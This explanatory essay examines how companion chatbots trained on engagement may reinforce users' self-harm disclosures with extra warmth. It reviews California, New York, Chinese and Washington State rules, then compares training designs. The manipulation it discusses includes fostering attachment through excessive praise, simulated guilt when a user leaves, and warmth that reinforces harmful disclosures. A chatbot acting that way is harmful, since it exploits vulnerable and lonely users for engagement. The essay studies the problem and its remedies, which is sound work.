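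Meta's stated goal for its AI characters was to increase engagement, with safety filters alongside. Character.AI's restrictions on open-ended chats for minors limit who can use the product, but they do not directly change what its models learn to do with adults.

Stated aims may affect how chatbots behave. Singh and colleagues found that chatbots from the same company responded similarly to users' growing attachment, and that responses differed more between companies. They take this as a sign that training choices affect the behaviour more than model size does, and that companies could change it.

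### What the law asks of the objective

Most laws on companion chatbots regulate notices and crisis procedures and leave the training objective to the company. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

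An early draft of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, or from encouraging more engagement. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

The provision on unpredictability drew on a sound principle, because behaviour that people reward only occasionally tends to persist. But it would not have covered a lonely user's chatbot that responds tenderly to every disclosure, because those responses are perfectly predictable. They also create a stronger contingency between disclosure and reward than occasional tenderness does. The provision on engagement addressed the problem better, though a court would have had to decide when a kind reply "encourages" more use.

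From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That figure could reveal a company that ignores self-harm altogether, but it doesn't measure whether the referrals helped, and a company could issue more of them to look diligent.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person. Neither state's law prevents a company from training a chatbot on return visits.

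Two other measures come closer to regulating the objective itself. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. In 2026, Washington State legislators took up House Bill 2225, which targets specific tactics used with minors, including excessive praise intended to foster attachment and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave.

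A ban on a design goal doesn't cover results that nobody intended. A company could truthfully say that it never aimed at dependence, even if its chatbot rewarded harmful disclosures because tender versions kept winning A/B tests. A ban on tactics would miss ordinary sympathy, which isn't a tactic. Ifländer and colleagues make a related point about safety tests, which is that some harms build up gradually without any single reply looking wrong. Regulators could avoid the problems with both bans by requiring companies to publish the results of a paired test, which measures the contingency whatever the company intended.

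### What each design costs people who need warmth

The designs differ most in what happens to someone who has hurt themselves and wants comfort tonight.

| Design | Extra warmth after disclosures | Possible cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Remove engagement signals | Stops growing, but the original gap stays | Small |
| Penalise the gap | Shrinks if the measure of warmth is sound | Severe if the chatbot cools towards everyone, small with a floor |
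| Reward safer coping and human contact | Shrinks only relative to warmth about safer choices | Repetitive referrals, especially hard on isolated people |
| Score later outcomes | Depends on what the outcomes show | Loss of privacy, and pressure to stay silent if the measure relies on disclosures |
| Remove the incentive to influence | Stays, but the model gains nothing from it | Less help with changes the user wants |

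Removing engagement signals from both training and release decisions is the easiest change to justify, because it takes no comfort away from anyone. It leaves the original gap in warmth between replies to self-harm disclosures and ordinary conversations, which a penalty with a floor could reduce by making ordinary conversations warmer. If a chatbot's attention turns out not to reinforce disclosures, users will have lost very little under either change, whereas closing the gap by making replies to self-harm disclosures colder would have taken comfort from people in pain for no benefit.

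Making a chatbot warmer in every conversation also gives lonely people one more reason to stay in. Rewarding the chatbot for encouraging human contact could partly offset this, provided that graders judge whether each suggestion suits the person. For now, users' later outcomes are more useful for checking the other designs than for training, because a mistaken measure does less damage in a study than in a reward that shapes every reply.
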